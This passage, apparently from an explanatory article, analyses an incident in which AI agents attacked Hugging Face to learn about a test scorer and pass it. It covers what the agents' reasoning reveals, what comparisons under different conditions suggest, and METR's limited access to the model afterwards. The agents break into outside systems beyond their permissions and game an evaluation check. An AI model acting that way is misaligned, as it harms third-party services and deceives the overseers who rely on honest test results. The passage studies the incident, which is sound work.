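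Reasoning of this kind is better evidence of what a system was trying to do next than of its underlying motives. It can show that an agent attacked Hugging Face to learn about the scorer, and that it wanted this information in order to pass. The explanation for why it tried so persistently to pass lies in its training, and the agent may have no information about that. The Decoder reports that METR wants companies to investigate the "motives" behind serious incidents and how training and deployment produced those motives. Investigators would need evidence beyond the agent's own account to do this.

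Comparing agents' behavior under different conditions gives better evidence of motive. If an instrumental goal drove the attack, such attacks should have been rarer when agents could do their tasks properly, and the figures on unsolved tasks fit that prediction. A wish to dominate Hugging Face would not obviously depend on whether a test was solvable. In a test that OpenAI built after the incident, models could also be more than a hundred times less likely to break into outside systems when they ran with the software and instructions of its public products. This suggests that the tendency depends heavily on the situation, although the figures are preliminary and come from the company whose agents caused the incident.

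An outside researcher might want to rerun the same agents without the message board, with solvable tasks, or with a clear statement that the scorer doesn't check their route to the flag. The last change would be especially informative, because if the agents attacked Hugging Face only to fool the check, they should then submit their flags and stop. But METR could not query the research model behind about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack. OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, and said its own researchers had no access to it either.
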